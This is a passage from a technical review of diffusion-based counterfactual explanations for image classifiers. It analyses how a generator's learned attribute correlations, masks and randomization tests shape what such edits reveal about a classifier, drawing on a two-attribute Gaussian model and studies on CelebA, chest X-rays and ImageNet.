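| 0.8 | 1.34 | −0.38 |

In the first row, the classifier uses grey hair. In the last, it treats grey hair as evidence of youth, but the edit still turns the hair grey because the prior pushes towards grey more strongly than the classifier pushes against it. The edited face can't show which case is true, even if it is realistic and the classifier confidently labels it "old". For any prior of this form, some classifier gives the same guided change.

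The lack of a change is just as ambiguous. With a correlation of 0.6, an edit guided by a classifier with weights of about (1, −0.37) would have the same hair as the unguided edit, even though the classifier uses hair.

A classifier that uses both attributes equally, *w* = (1, 1), gives a guided change of (2.46, 2.46) under the correlated prior and (2.00, 2.00) under the uncorrelated one. The proportions are right in both cases, because the weights already point in the direction of the correlation, and only the size differs. Of the 2.46 added to grey hair, 1.80 comes from the classifier's weight on hair and 0.66 from its weight on age. With *w* = (1, −1), the weights go against the correlation, and each attribute changes by only 1.14, compared with 2.00 under the uncorrelated prior. Edits therefore exaggerate cues that fit the data's correlations and understate cues that go against them.

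A very good classifier could have the weights *w* = (1, 0). *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) derives the gradient of an ideal classifier for data in which every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance. For two classes, and without noise, the gradient points along Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages. If old faces exceed young ones by 1 in age cues and 0.6 in grey hair on average, and Σ describes the variation within each class, the result is (1, 0). The ideal classifier ignores hair because it adds no information once the age cues are known. An edit that turns a typical young face into a typical old one should still make the hair greyer by 0.6. That change accurately reflects how old people look, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier uses hair.

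If two attributes are perfectly correlated, even full knowledge of the prior doesn't reveal which one the classifier uses. With a correlation of 1 and κ = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a guided change of (1.33, 1.33). *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in its argument for counterfactuals. All circles in a dataset are twice as large as the squares, so a classifier might use size instead of shape. The paper predicts that counterfactuals would reveal this shortcut by showing larger squares and smaller circles. A larger square that the classifier calls a circle would be strong evidence, but a generator that has learned this dataset well has never seen a large square. It would probably turn the small square into a large circle whether the classifier uses size or shape.

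### A stronger closeness term

The two-attribute model shows how much a stronger closeness term reduces the accompanying change. For *w* = (1, 0) and λ = 4, the guided change depends on κ as follows.

| Closeness weight κ | Change in age cues | Change in grey hair | Hair change per unit of age change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
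| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The last column is 0.9375/(1.5625 + κ), which shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero. The edit also shrinks, so it may no longer flip the label. Restoring the age change of 1.80 at κ = 10 takes a guidance strength of about 20.7, and hair then changes by 0.15, down from 0.66.

As κ grows, *M* approaches the identity divided by κ, so the edit follows the classifier's gradient. But on photographs this brings back adversarial examples, because the prior's filtering weakens along with its tendency to turn the edit towards grey hair.

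Subtracting the edit made with λ = 0 removes the whole unguided change, including the 0.38 of grey hair that the woman would have gained with no classifier. It leaves the 0.66, which the prior also adds, but only when the classifier guides the edit. An auditor who attributes the difference between guided and unguided edits to the classifier would still report that it uses hair.

She should also compare many edits, or use the same random noise for both versions. Individual draws in this model scatter around *x*\* with a standard deviation of 0.67 in each attribute, about the size of the accompanying change.

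### What each test can identify

The guided change is λ*Mw*, so a test can recover the classifier's weights *w* only if it removes the effect of *M* or measures *M*. Anyone who knew the prior could recover *w* by multiplying the guided change by (Σ⁻¹ + κ*I*)/λ. For the correlated prior, this converts (1.80, 0.66) back to (1, 0). A diffusion model trained on photographs has no known Σ, so researchers change the classifier or the image instead.

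Replacing the classifier with a random one tests whether the edit depends on the classifier. With random weights of (−0.5, 0.9), for example, the guided change under the correlated prior is (−0.31, 1.29), clearly different from the original (1.80, 0.66), so the edit does depend on the classifier. But a classifier that uses hair, with weights (0.90, 0.33) and an uncorrelated prior, would also pass this test, so passing does not show which changes come from the classifier's weights. Failing is more informative, because if the edits hardly differ, something other than the classifier, such as a text prompt, must be producing them.

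A large set of random classifiers could, in principle, reveal the prior. If their weights on age and hair were independent and equally variable, changes in age and hair would correlate at about 0.65 under the correlated prior and at 0 under the uncorrelated one. But a randomly initialised neural network does not have independent weights on wrinkles and hair colour.

Comparing two classifiers tells an auditor more. Suppose one was trained to use hair, *w* = (1, 1), and the other was trained not to, *w* = (1, 0). Their guided changes under the correlated prior are (2.46, 2.46) and (1.80, 0.66). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the unguided change and the accompanying change they share, leaving (0.66, 1.80). The larger difference is in hair, as it should be. But the edits also differ by 0.66 in the age cues, which both classifiers weight equally, because the prior mixes the two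 cues in the difference as it does in each edit. An auditor who knows which cue the training was meant to change can confirm that it shows up in the edits, but one who doesn't know might report two cues.

Two real classifiers also differ in more than the cue under study. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, kept the internal representation of images and texts fixed and retrained only the classifier's final linear layer, with different starting values and regularisation. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the success of a standard counterfactual search changed substantially. Their search used no generator, and they measured success, distance and effort, not which attributes changed. Still, the result is a good reason to train several classifiers of each kind before attributing a difference between edits to one cue.

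To recover the weight on hair, the auditor can leave the edit aside, change only the hair by an amount δ and read the classifier's score. The score changes by

$$w^\top(x+\delta e_2)-w^\top x=\delta\,w_2$$

where *e*₂ is the direction of the hair axis and *w*₂ the weight on hair. The prior doesn't appear. For the three classifiers in the first table, one extra unit of grey hair changes the score by 0.33, 0 and −0.38, and the ambiguity is gone. The test does require the auditor to suspect hair in the first place. It also takes the classifier to unusual images, since under the correlated prior a young face with grey hair, (−1, 1), is only about 15% as common as the woman's own (−1, −1). A linear classifier responds to hair in the same way everywhere, but a neural network may not.

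### Theory for real generators

Published theory shows the same turn in generators more complicated than a two-dimensional Gaussian. Dombrowski and colleagues studied counterfactuals made with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that map simple random numbers to images. Their method follows the classifier's gradient in the space of random numbers and then maps the result back to an image. To a first approximation, each step changes the image by

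$$\eta\,J J^\top\,\nabla f$$

where η is the step size, ∇*f* the classifier's gradient on the image and *J* the matrix of the generator's own derivatives. The product *JJ*ᵀ belongs entirely to the generator. If the data are the two attributes above, it equals Σ, and a gradient of (1, 0) becomes a step in the direction (1, 0.6). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow the step vanishes in directions that lead away from the data. This is what keeps the edits realistic, but the matrix also reweights the directions that remain. They use the result to show why the method avoids adversarial examples and do not treat the reweighting as a problem for the explanation.

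*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to diffusion and flow-matching models run without fresh randomness, so that each starting noise leads to one output. Gradient descent on the starting noise is equivalent to gradient descent along the learned data manifold, up to terms of second order in the step size. The paper applies this result to proteins, and its procedure differs from the perturb-and-denoise loop, which adds the classifier's gradient at every step.

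Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, come closer to that loop, and their result is the nearest published match to the formula for *x*\*. They let a diffusion model generate a batch of samples, take the gradient of an objective *f* at the batch's average, use it to guide the next batch, and repeat. If the model has learned only the mean μ and covariance Σ of its training data, the average of the samples ends up near the maximum of

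$$f(x)-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where ρ sets the strength of the prior. For a linear objective *w*ᵀ*x* the maximum is at μ + Σ*w*/ρ, so the push turns exactly as in the two-attribute model with κ = 0. There is no original photograph in their setting and hence no closeness term.

They also prove that when data of any distribution lies in a flat, lower-dimensional subspace, guidance that passes through the model's estimate of the clean image, as in DVCE, stays in that subspace whatever the objective's gradient. The part of a classifier's gradient that points out of the subspace therefore has no effect on the edit. This is the same as the perfect-correlation case, but with many more dimensions.

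Guo and colleagues tested the prior's effect with real neural networks. In a simulation with a 14.8-million-parameter network, the objective levelled off below its maximum. They also ran Stable Diffusion with an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. The score again rose and then levelled off, at a higher value when the guidance was stronger, while the images became more abstract. These results are consistent with the prior limiting the edit, but the experiments didn't test whether the prior adds particular attributes.

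### Where the simple model fails

A single Gaussian is a crude description of faces, but Wang and Vastola found that it approximates trained diffusion models well at moderate to high noise. They could replace the first 15 to 30% of the generation steps with the Gaussian formula and still get high-quality images. At low noise, a mixture of many Gaussians fits better. Counterfactual methods start from a partly noised photograph, so they skip some of the steps where the single Gaussian is most accurate. In a mixture, the correlations that matter late in the edit are those among faces similar to the one being edited, so the accompanying change may differ from person to person.

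In practice, guidance doesn't reach the maximum exactly either. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses the usual shortcut of evaluating the objective on one or a few predicted clean images instead of averaging over all the possible ones. With a Gaussian prior and an objective that falls off with the squared distance from a target point, the shortcut overshoots. In a direction where exact guidance would move the average 63% of the way to the target, the single-image version moves it all the way. The overshoot depends on the data's variance in each direction, so it can change the edit's direction as well as its length. For a linear score, the shortcut is exact under a Gaussian prior, so the two-attribute model doesn't show this error.

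The theory of prompts has a similar gap. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two standard samplers, when used with classifier-free guidance, generates the distribution that the guidance formula suggests.

The model also leaves out any auxiliary classifier, such as the robust one that Augustin and colleagues use. If the target classifier uses only age, the robust classifier uses only hair, and the cone projection mixes them at 30 degrees, the guided change at κ = 1 and λ = 4 becomes (1.89, 1.47). The change in grey hair more than doubles, from 0.66 to 1.47, even though the target classifier and the prior stay the same.

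Perhaps the model's largest simplification is that it has two attributes, both named in advance, whereas a photograph doesn't come with a list of attributes. Some changes in an edit will be hard to name, and an auditor can't change a cue separately until she has noticed it.

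## Changes that come from the generator's learned correlations

In the two-attribute model, the prior turns the hair grey although the classifier ignores hair. The most direct way to look for this effect in real pictures is to edit them without a classifier. If other attributes still change along with the intended one, a classifier can't be the cause.

### Edits made without a classifier

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) edits chest X-rays to create kinds that are rare in existing collections, to test whether medical image models cope with them. Its diffusion model was trained on 487,680 X-rays paired with either the summary from the radiologist's report or a list of abnormalities. A text prompt steers each edit through classifier-free guidance, so no classifier is involved.

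One task studied by Pérez-García and colleagues concerned pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that appears on an X-ray as two thin white lines. In the collection they edited, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. They prompted the diffusion model with "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest. In their example, the edit removed both the pneumothorax and the drain. They conclude that the model had learned to associate the two.

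This prompt describes the whole chest as normal, so removing the drain was arguably part of the requested edit. With the narrower prompt "No pneumothorax", the same prompt-only method kept most of a drain but did not remove the disease, and it also altered the heart and abdomen.

Another complication is that the model had never seen images from this collection. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing unfamiliar images makes them look more like the training images, which would be closer to an unguided change than to an accompanying one. Perhaps for this reason, when they removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays in another unfamiliar collection, the markers that label the patient's left or right side also vanished, the contrast fell and the field of view shifted. A link between the disease and the markers could explain why the markers vanished, but could hardly explain the shift in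 the field of view.

A further test avoids the problem with the prompt by using DiffEdit, an earlier editing method that chooses which region to edit by comparing the diffusion model's responses to the old and new prompts. Pérez-García and colleagues changed only the words about the pneumothorax, so the region should have covered only the pneumothorax, but it often included the drain as well or covered the drain instead. They measured the region's overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax and got a Dice score of 18.4, where 100 is a perfect match, or 33.8 when they tuned the settings separately for each image. The score also drops when the region misses part of the pneumothorax, so it doesn't measure only the correlation between pneumothorax and drain.

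Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, ran into similar trouble with faces. Their diffusion model takes attribute labels instead of a prompt, and they combine it with a structural causal model, which specifies which attributes cause which others. An edit has three steps:

1. The program runs the denoising backwards with the original labels, to find the noise that would reproduce the photograph.
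2. It changes one label, together with any labels that depend on it.
3. It denoises from the same noise with the new labels.

Reusing the noise helps preserve the person's identity. The guidance is again classifier-free. Rasal and colleagues used 64 by 64 pixel face images with labels for smiling, an open mouth and eyeglasses, and treated smiling as a cause of the open mouth. In preliminary experiments, changing "smiling" sometimes also removed people's hair or glasses.

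Rasal and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, so they gave the model four more labels, "Male", "Wearing Lipstick", "Bald" and "Wearing Hat", and held them fixed during the edit. If "smiling" is almost the only information the model has about a face, the label stands for whatever smiling celebrities tend to have in common. Supplying the other attributes separately means the "smiling" label represents fewer of those shared traits. After each smile edit with the extra labels, a separate classifier checked the glasses. Its F1 score, which is 100 if it finds every pair of glasses and raises no false alarms, ranged from 95 to almost 100 depending on the settings. They mention the earlier failures without giving a rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

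The remedy also requires labels for the right attributes. In an experiment on mammograms, the same researchers removed about 95% of triangular skin markers and 92% of circular ones while holding the labels for cancer and breast density fixed. They could do this because other researchers had labelled 22,012 affected mammograms by hand, after finding that classifiers associated the markers with cancer.

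*Causal-Adapter* (2026) claims more broadly that, in diffusion models that take attribute labels, changing one attribute often changes others that nobody intervened on. It attributes this to earlier methods trying to separate the attributes in an additional image-encoding network, which has limited effect on the representation the diffusion model denoises.

The paper's own method leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and adds a smaller trainable network that feeds in the attribute values. The simplest version had the same fault. In its cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that respond to each word or attribute, the attributes did not line up with the right places, and the edits spilled over into other features. The researchers then tied each attribute to its own word in the prompt and added a training penalty that pushes the representations of different attributes apart.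 In their CelebA examples, prompt-based editing methods also mix up attributes, even though no target classifier is involved.

Both papers describe a fault that their own methods are meant to fix, so their examples may be unusually striking. Neither treats every correlated change as a fault. In *Causal-Adapter*, an edit towards "older" is supposed to change beards and baldness if the causal diagram links them to age. Whether such changes belong in an explanation is a separate question. But a causal diagram would not link smiling to baldness, so when an edit to one changes the other, the most likely source is the generator's training data.

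### Adding beards to women

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* presents C-VCE, a method that puts a classifier inside the diffusion model. The researchers trained the two together on CelebA. Halfway through the denoising network, the small classifier estimates the probabilities of named attributes, such as "Smiling" and "Young", and the second half of the network uses these values to remove noise. To edit a face, a user overwrites one of the values, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect. The gradient of a classifier, which the paper's overview describes as external, selects the region where the edit may act, but the generator supplies what appears there.

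The researchers asked C-VCE to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. They compared it with L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed images and steers the edit with an external classifier's gradient. A separate classifier found a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's edits and 1.3% of C-VCE's. In the paper's main comparison, C-VCE was nearly as effective as L-DVCE, flipping 97.9% of labels against 99.8%.

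The researchers explain that C-VCE has learned the joint distribution of attributes in CelebA and therefore tends not to generate combinations that are rare there. The request sets "beard" to 1 and leaves "female" at 1, but almost no training photographs have both values. The noisy picture still shows a woman, and women in the training data nearly always have bare chins. A bare chin is therefore the most probable way to fill in the missing detail, and the value for "beard" has too little effect to change that.

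The generator's correlations can block a change as well as add one. In the two-attribute model, they also weakened the edit when the classifier's weights went against the correlation. Suppose an auditor's classifier treats a beard as a sign of age on any face. A generator like C-VCE would rarely add a beard to a photograph of a woman, so the auditor might conclude that beards don't matter to the classifier.

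The two percentages make the comparison look cleaner than it is. L-DVCE also denoises with a diffusion model, and it still pasted facial hair onto most of the women, with visible artefacts. The correlations therefore make the edit difficult, but strong guidance from an external classifier can overcome them. C-VCE also changed the women's pictures. Their average L1 distance from the originals was 0.0182, slightly more than the 0.0156 in the main comparison, where nearly every edit succeeded. Something other than a beard must have changed, perhaps only fine detail lost in noising and denoising. The paper's example picture is also confusing, because it labels the C-VCE edit "Female = 0, Beard = 1", while the text describes a woman who keeps her apparent gender and gets no beard.

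The researchers also edited faces towards "male". C-VCE removed make-up but kept the length of the hair. They attribute this to CelebA containing men with long hair, whereas make-up is more strongly tied to gender. This is plausible, because lipstick and "Male" have a strong negative correlation in CelebA. But the gradient-based region may also have contributed, since everything outside it stays close to the original. If the region covered the face but not the hair, the hair would have kept its length whatever the generator had learned.

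C-VCE edits change make-up even though no separate target classifier steers the content. The make-up changes in DiME edits, which led Jeanneret and colleagues to suspect their gender classifier of relying on make-up, are therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

### Dark patches on women's chins

In most diffusion counterfactuals the target classifier does steer the edit, and then the source of a correlated change is harder to settle. A good example comes from ACE, a 2023 method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, who also developed DiME. ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to filter it:

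1. The program adds noise to the picture, denoises it and passes the result to the target classifier.
2. It changes the picture in many small steps that raise the score of the chosen class, while a penalty on distance keeps the picture close to the original. Because the classifier sees only denoised pictures, faint adversarial patterns have little effect on its score.
3. It marks the areas that changed most. The diffusion model then redraws the picture so that these areas keep their changes and blend into the rest, which comes from the original photograph.

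*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* compares ACE with its own method, CECAS. In some of ACE's edits from "young" to "old", women gained dark patches on their chins. The CECAS researchers attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. They mark the patches on example pictures but don't say how often they occur.

That correlation is in the photographs, so either network could have learned it. If the target classifier learned it, darkening the chin raises the score for "old", so the attack darkens the chin. The diffusion model is unlikely to draw a full beard on a woman, so only a smudge remains. If the diffusion model learned it, the attack may have pushed only toward older skin, and the denoising added a trace of the stubble that often goes with older skin on men. This could happen on a woman's face because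 noise can hide enough of the face to obscure the person's apparent gender.

The beard experiment with C-VCE makes the first account somewhat more likely. A generator trained on CelebA almost never gave women beards, even when asked to directly, whereas L-DVCE often did when guided by an external classifier. But the generators and their settings differed, and the patches could also be artifacts of the attack that have little to do with beards. Making the same edits with a classifier known to ignore the chin would be a better test.

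CECAS also provides some evidence that the classifier uses cues of this kind. The method starts from the target classifier's internal features and trains another network to split them into a part that causes the label and a "spurious" part that only correlates with it. A small auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone, and a penalty applies during the edit whenever that prediction changes. The share of flipped labels fell steadily as the researchers increased the penalty's weight, and they infer that many of the flips at lower weights relied on shortcuts.

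If they are right, the target classifier contributes some of the unwanted changes. But almost any extra penalty makes a label harder to flip, so the fall in the flip rate is weak evidence by itself. The conclusion also depends on whether the split into causal and spurious parts is correct, which is hard to check for features inside a neural network.

This remedy creates a problem for auditors. The paper acknowledges that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but its method deliberately holds them fixed, on the grounds that changing them is rarely useful to the reader. If the classifier does judge women's age partly by dark chins, the resulting edit hides the fault an auditor is looking for.

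The same paper measured how many attributes change besides the intended one. The table gives the average number per face on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of the dataset.

| Intended change | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 2.52 | 2.76 | 2.42 |
| Age | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.33 |
| Gender | 7.55 | 9.66 | 8.30 |

Age edits change about twice as many other attributes as smile edits with ACE and CECAS, and gender edits change at least three times as many as smile edits with all three methods. This is expected if the changes follow correlations in the data, because "Male" correlates with many other CelebA attributes. But the target classifier learned from similar data, so the pattern could come from either the classifier or the diffusion model.

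ACE flipped only 26.75% of the gender labels but altered 9.66 other attributes on average, the most in the table. CECAS flipped 99.95% and altered fewer. At least for ACE, then, many attributes changed in edits that didn't flip the target classifier's prediction. Those changes may have come from the generator, but they could also have come from an attack that shifted many cues without shifting them far enough to flip the prediction.

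Keeping the "spurious" factors fixed helped only a little. In age edits, CECAS changed 5.33 attributes and ACE changed 5.73. In smile edits on ordinary CelebA images, CECAS changed more attributes than ACE, 2.29 against 2.05. Either CECAS does not isolate the right factors, or many of the accompanying changes do not come from the factors it controls. The second could happen if the generator adds correlated attributes.

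### What masks can prevent

Correlated features often sit in different parts of an image, so several researchers restrict edits with a mask, a map of which areas may change. Pérez-García and colleagues use an "edit" mask and a "keep" mask. In their example, the edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the prompt steers the denoising there. The keep mask covers the drain, where the program undoes any change after each denoising step. The diffusion model may adjust the rest of the image without the prompt, to avoid visible seams at the borders.

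This removed the disease and kept the drain. Discarding poor edits with a model that compares images with text left 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set had only 16. A classifier trained on the original collection to detect pneumothorax was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it had learned to rely on the drain. A second classifier, trained on other data and also taught to outline both the disease and the drain, was right on 93.7% and 81.7%. Bad editing can't easily explain the first classifier's drop in accuracy, because the second did much better on the same images.

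In this case the generator has learned the same correlation that the classifier uses as a shortcut. A counterfactual made without masks might remove the drain for either classifier. The two edited X-rays could look alike, but the auditor would be right to report a shortcut in the first classifier and largely wrong to report one in the second.

The masks also limited changes unrelated to drains. In another experiment, Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid to healthy lungs and checked whether a second model could still find the lungs' original outlines. Its Dice score was 95.5 on the unedited images, 80.1 after prompt-only edits and 93.9 after masked edits that were otherwise comparable. But they warn that generative editing can't completely rule out unwanted changes. Their approach also assumes that correlated features mostly don't overlap in the image, and someone must outline the drain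 beforehand.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, apply the idea to actual explanations, where a target classifier steers the edit. They start with an example from an earlier method, which edited an image of a bird that the classifier labels a jay, with "bulbul" as the target class. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. They argue that nobody can tell from such an edit why the label flipped, and that people may pick out the change that confirms what they already believed.

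Their own method, RCSB, redraws only a chosen region of the picture. A user can draw the region by hand, or the program can score how much each pixel contributed to the original label, add up the scores within small squares and select the highest-scoring squares. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, edits limited to 10% to 30% of the picture flipped 94.7% to 100% of labels, so the constraint doesn't make it hard to change the classifier's decision.

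Sobieski and colleagues edited the jay's head and body separately, using a mask for each, and both edits changed the classifier's label to bulbul. They argue that this method lets one say with certainty whether the new label rests on the head or on the feathers. They are right about the location, because if every pixel outside the masked region is unchanged, the cause of the new label must lie inside it.

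Some changes inside the region may not have affected the classifier. A bird classifier may respond only to the colour of the head, while the generator also changes the beak because it has learned which beaks go with which head colours. In CelebA, make-up is correlated with the "Young" label, so an edit towards "old" that is restricted to the skin can add the wrinkles the classifier responds to and also remove make-up that it ignores. A mask cannot separate the wrinkles from the make-up when they occupy the same pixels.

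In the two-attribute model, masking the hair amounts to holding the hair value at −1, its value in the woman's photograph. With a correlation of 0.6, κ = 1 and λ = 4, a classifier that uses only the age cues now gives a guided change of (1.56, 0) instead of (1.80, 0.66). The mask removes the change in hair, but it also slightly reduces the change in the age cues, because dark hair makes an old face less likely under the prior.

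But a classifier that uses hair as much as the age cues, *w* = (1, 1), gives exactly the same masked edit, because the hair is outside the mask and can't change. A mask made from this classifier's own heatmap would probably include the hair, but one drawn by hand might not. If both attributes lie inside the mask, as wrinkles and make-up do, the calculation is the same as with no mask, and the accompanying change returns in full.

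## Replacing the classifier with a random one, or with none

A mask limits where an edit can change a picture, but it doesn't show which network caused the changes inside it. An auditor can check this by repeating the edit with a classifier that has learned nothing, or with no classifier. If the dark-haired woman's hair turns just as grey, the change doesn't depend on the trained classifier.

### Randomization tests for saliency maps

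The idea comes from research on saliency maps, which are heatmaps that score each pixel by how much it matters to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a weight test and a label test. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps from before and after. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They randomized the whole network, one layer at a time, or all layers from the output down to some depth.

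In the label test, a new copy of the network is trained on shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Suppose someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and trained a network on them. If its heatmaps matched those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

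Some popular methods failed. Plain gradients changed when the weights did, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmap for a trained and a randomized network. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. They still looked convincing because people expect a classifier to respond to the edges of the main object.

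Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image itself. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized many layers, the heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer matched the original ones. They traced the outline to the multiplication. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the product also looked like the image.

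### The same tests for edits

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that their approach applies to any explanation method, but applying it to edits takes some care. An edited photograph consists mostly of the original, much as the integrated-gradients heatmap consisted partly of the bird, so two edits of the same woman will look alike whatever classifiers guided them. The auditor has to compare the changes from the original, for example by using an oracle classifier to check for grey hair, glasses and make-up before and after each edit.

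The random noise also has to be the same in both runs, because otherwise the edits will differ even if the classifier has no effect. Jeanneret and colleagues made five DiME edits of each face with the same classifier but different noise, and measured the differences between them with LPIPS. This distance compares a pretrained image-recognition network's responses to matching patches of two pictures, and is 0 for identical pictures. The average distance between two edits of the same face was 0.213. Farid and colleagues also found that the noise influences which features their method, LDCE, adds or removes.

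LDCE draws noise only once, when it adds noise to the picture, so keeping the noise the same is easy. DiME also draws noise at every denoising step, so keeping it the same requires saving and reusing all of those draws.

### Six trained classifiers and an untrained one

Väth and colleagues ran the weight test on DVCE, a diffusion method, using six classifiers trained on ImageNet and an untrained AlexNet (an early image classifier) with random weights. They edited 300 photographs, all 50 validation images from each of six classes such as cheetah, coral reef and burrito, and edited each one towards eleven target classes. Their main results use only the target most closely related to each original class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato.

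They ran everything with and without DVCE's cone projection, which mixes in gradients from a robust helper classifier. The helper was one of the six trained classifiers, so its edits are the same with or without the projection. They made 92,400 edits in total, including those for a further comparison described below.

The five trained networks other than SimCLR served as oracle classifiers, but none was used to score its own edits. The table gives the range of oracle target accuracy across these oracles, which is the share of edits that each one assigned to the chosen class. The figures without the helper come from subtracting the differences that Väth and colleagues report, so they may be off by a percentage point.

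| Classifier guiding the edit | Flip rate, with helper | Oracle target accuracy, with helper | Oracle target accuracy, without helper | LPIPS, with helper | LPIPS, without helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper) | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| U-Net encoder, trained on noisy images | 99% | 36–57% | 5–30% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
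| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 1–3% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Väth and colleagues expected a random classifier to produce no meaningful changes. The untrained network never assigned an edit to the chosen class, but the five oracles assigned 14% to 23% of its edits to that class. Someone shown a cheetah edited into a leopard would have taken the edit as an explanation of a network that can't distinguish the two animals.

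Without the helper, the share fell to between 0% and 4%, so the helper had caused nearly all of these changes of class. Väth and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The geometry of the cone also makes this likely, because an untrained network's gradient is unrelated to the helper's, and two unrelated directions in a space with many thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The program then uses the edge of the cone, where the helper's gradient has the largest share the method allows. The diffusion model probably removes the random network's contribution as noise.

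One of the five oracles was the helper itself, whose gradients had been used to make the edits. It put 21% of the edits in the chosen class, within the range of the other four, so it was not the only classifier to detect the changes. The figures varied a lot between the six original classes, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 points. They were lower, roughly 5% to 8%, when the target was unrelated to the original class. The helper apparently needed an image already close to the target.

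The trained AlexNet is the best comparison because it has the same architecture as the random network. Four oracles classified 32% to 43% of the trained network's edits as the chosen class, compared with 14% to 22% of the random network's. Depending on the oracle, the random network's rate was between about a third and two thirds of the trained network's. An auditor who attributed all the leopard features in AlexNet's edits to AlexNet would therefore probably be including many that came from the helper.

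The random network's edits also did better than SimCLR's with all five oracles. SimCLR learned its features from unlabelled pictures and got 74% of ImageNet labels right. Väth and colleagues suggest that its gradients often point in a different direction from the helper's, so that the compromise between them isn't useful. But the random network's gradients should differ from the helper's at least as much. Perhaps the diffusion model removes the random gradients but keeps part of SimCLR's, which then pull the edit away from the helper's direction. Nobody seems to have checked this.

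### How much of the visible change needs a trained classifier

Without the helper, the changes of class almost disappeared, but the visible changes remained. The random network's edits still differed from the originals by an LPIPS of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for ConvNeXt and Swin. With the helper, their average pixel distance from the originals was only about 5% below that of ConvNeXt's edits. Much of the visible change in such edits can therefore arise without a trained classifier.

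The 0.03 difference between 0.25 and 0.22 doesn't measure ConvNeXt's contribution, because LPIPS distances from the original don't show whether two edits made the same changes. One edit might change the fur and the other the grass behind the animal, and both could lie 0.25 from the original. Väth and colleagues don't report the relevant figure, which is the distance between the random network's edit and ConvNeXt's edit of the same photograph, made with the same noise.

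They also did no run without a classifier, so the 0.22 may include some push from the random gradients as well as the unguided change. This is more likely with DVCE than with some other methods, because it rescales the gradients so that even a network whose output hardly responds to the picture can push at full strength.

Väth and colleagues present another result as confirmation that cone projection caused the image changes for the random network. They kept the helper but applied the classifiers directly to the noisy pictures instead of the estimated clean ones. This cut ConvNeXt's flip rate by 58 points but had almost no effect on the random network's edits. That fits the idea that the random network contributed little, but it doesn't identify what did contribute. The helper had trained on noisy pictures, so its gradients would be useful either way, and the unguided change would be the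 same. The run without the helper separates the helper's effect from the unguided change much better, linking the change of class to the helper and most of the visible change to something else.

### Why the random network's flip rate was zero

The flip rate doesn't depend on accuracy, although Väth and colleagues find the zero flip rate consistent with the untrained network's inability to classify images correctly. The flip rate measures only how often the network's top class for the edited picture is the chosen one, and even an accurate network can give the chosen class for arbitrary reasons, as adversarial examples show.

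A likelier explanation is that an untrained network's output barely varies from one image to another. Its random weights will give the same few of the thousand classes the highest scores for nearly every picture. Guidance can raise the score for "leopard", but changing the picture may not raise it enough to reach the top class. The diffusion model also removes noise-like patterns, which would probably raise the score most. The study doesn't report the size of the random network's gradients or the classes it predicted, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

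The edits also didn't "flip" the network's predictions in the usual sense, because the random network got 0% of ImageNet labels right and so hadn't labelled the cheetahs "cheetah" to begin with.

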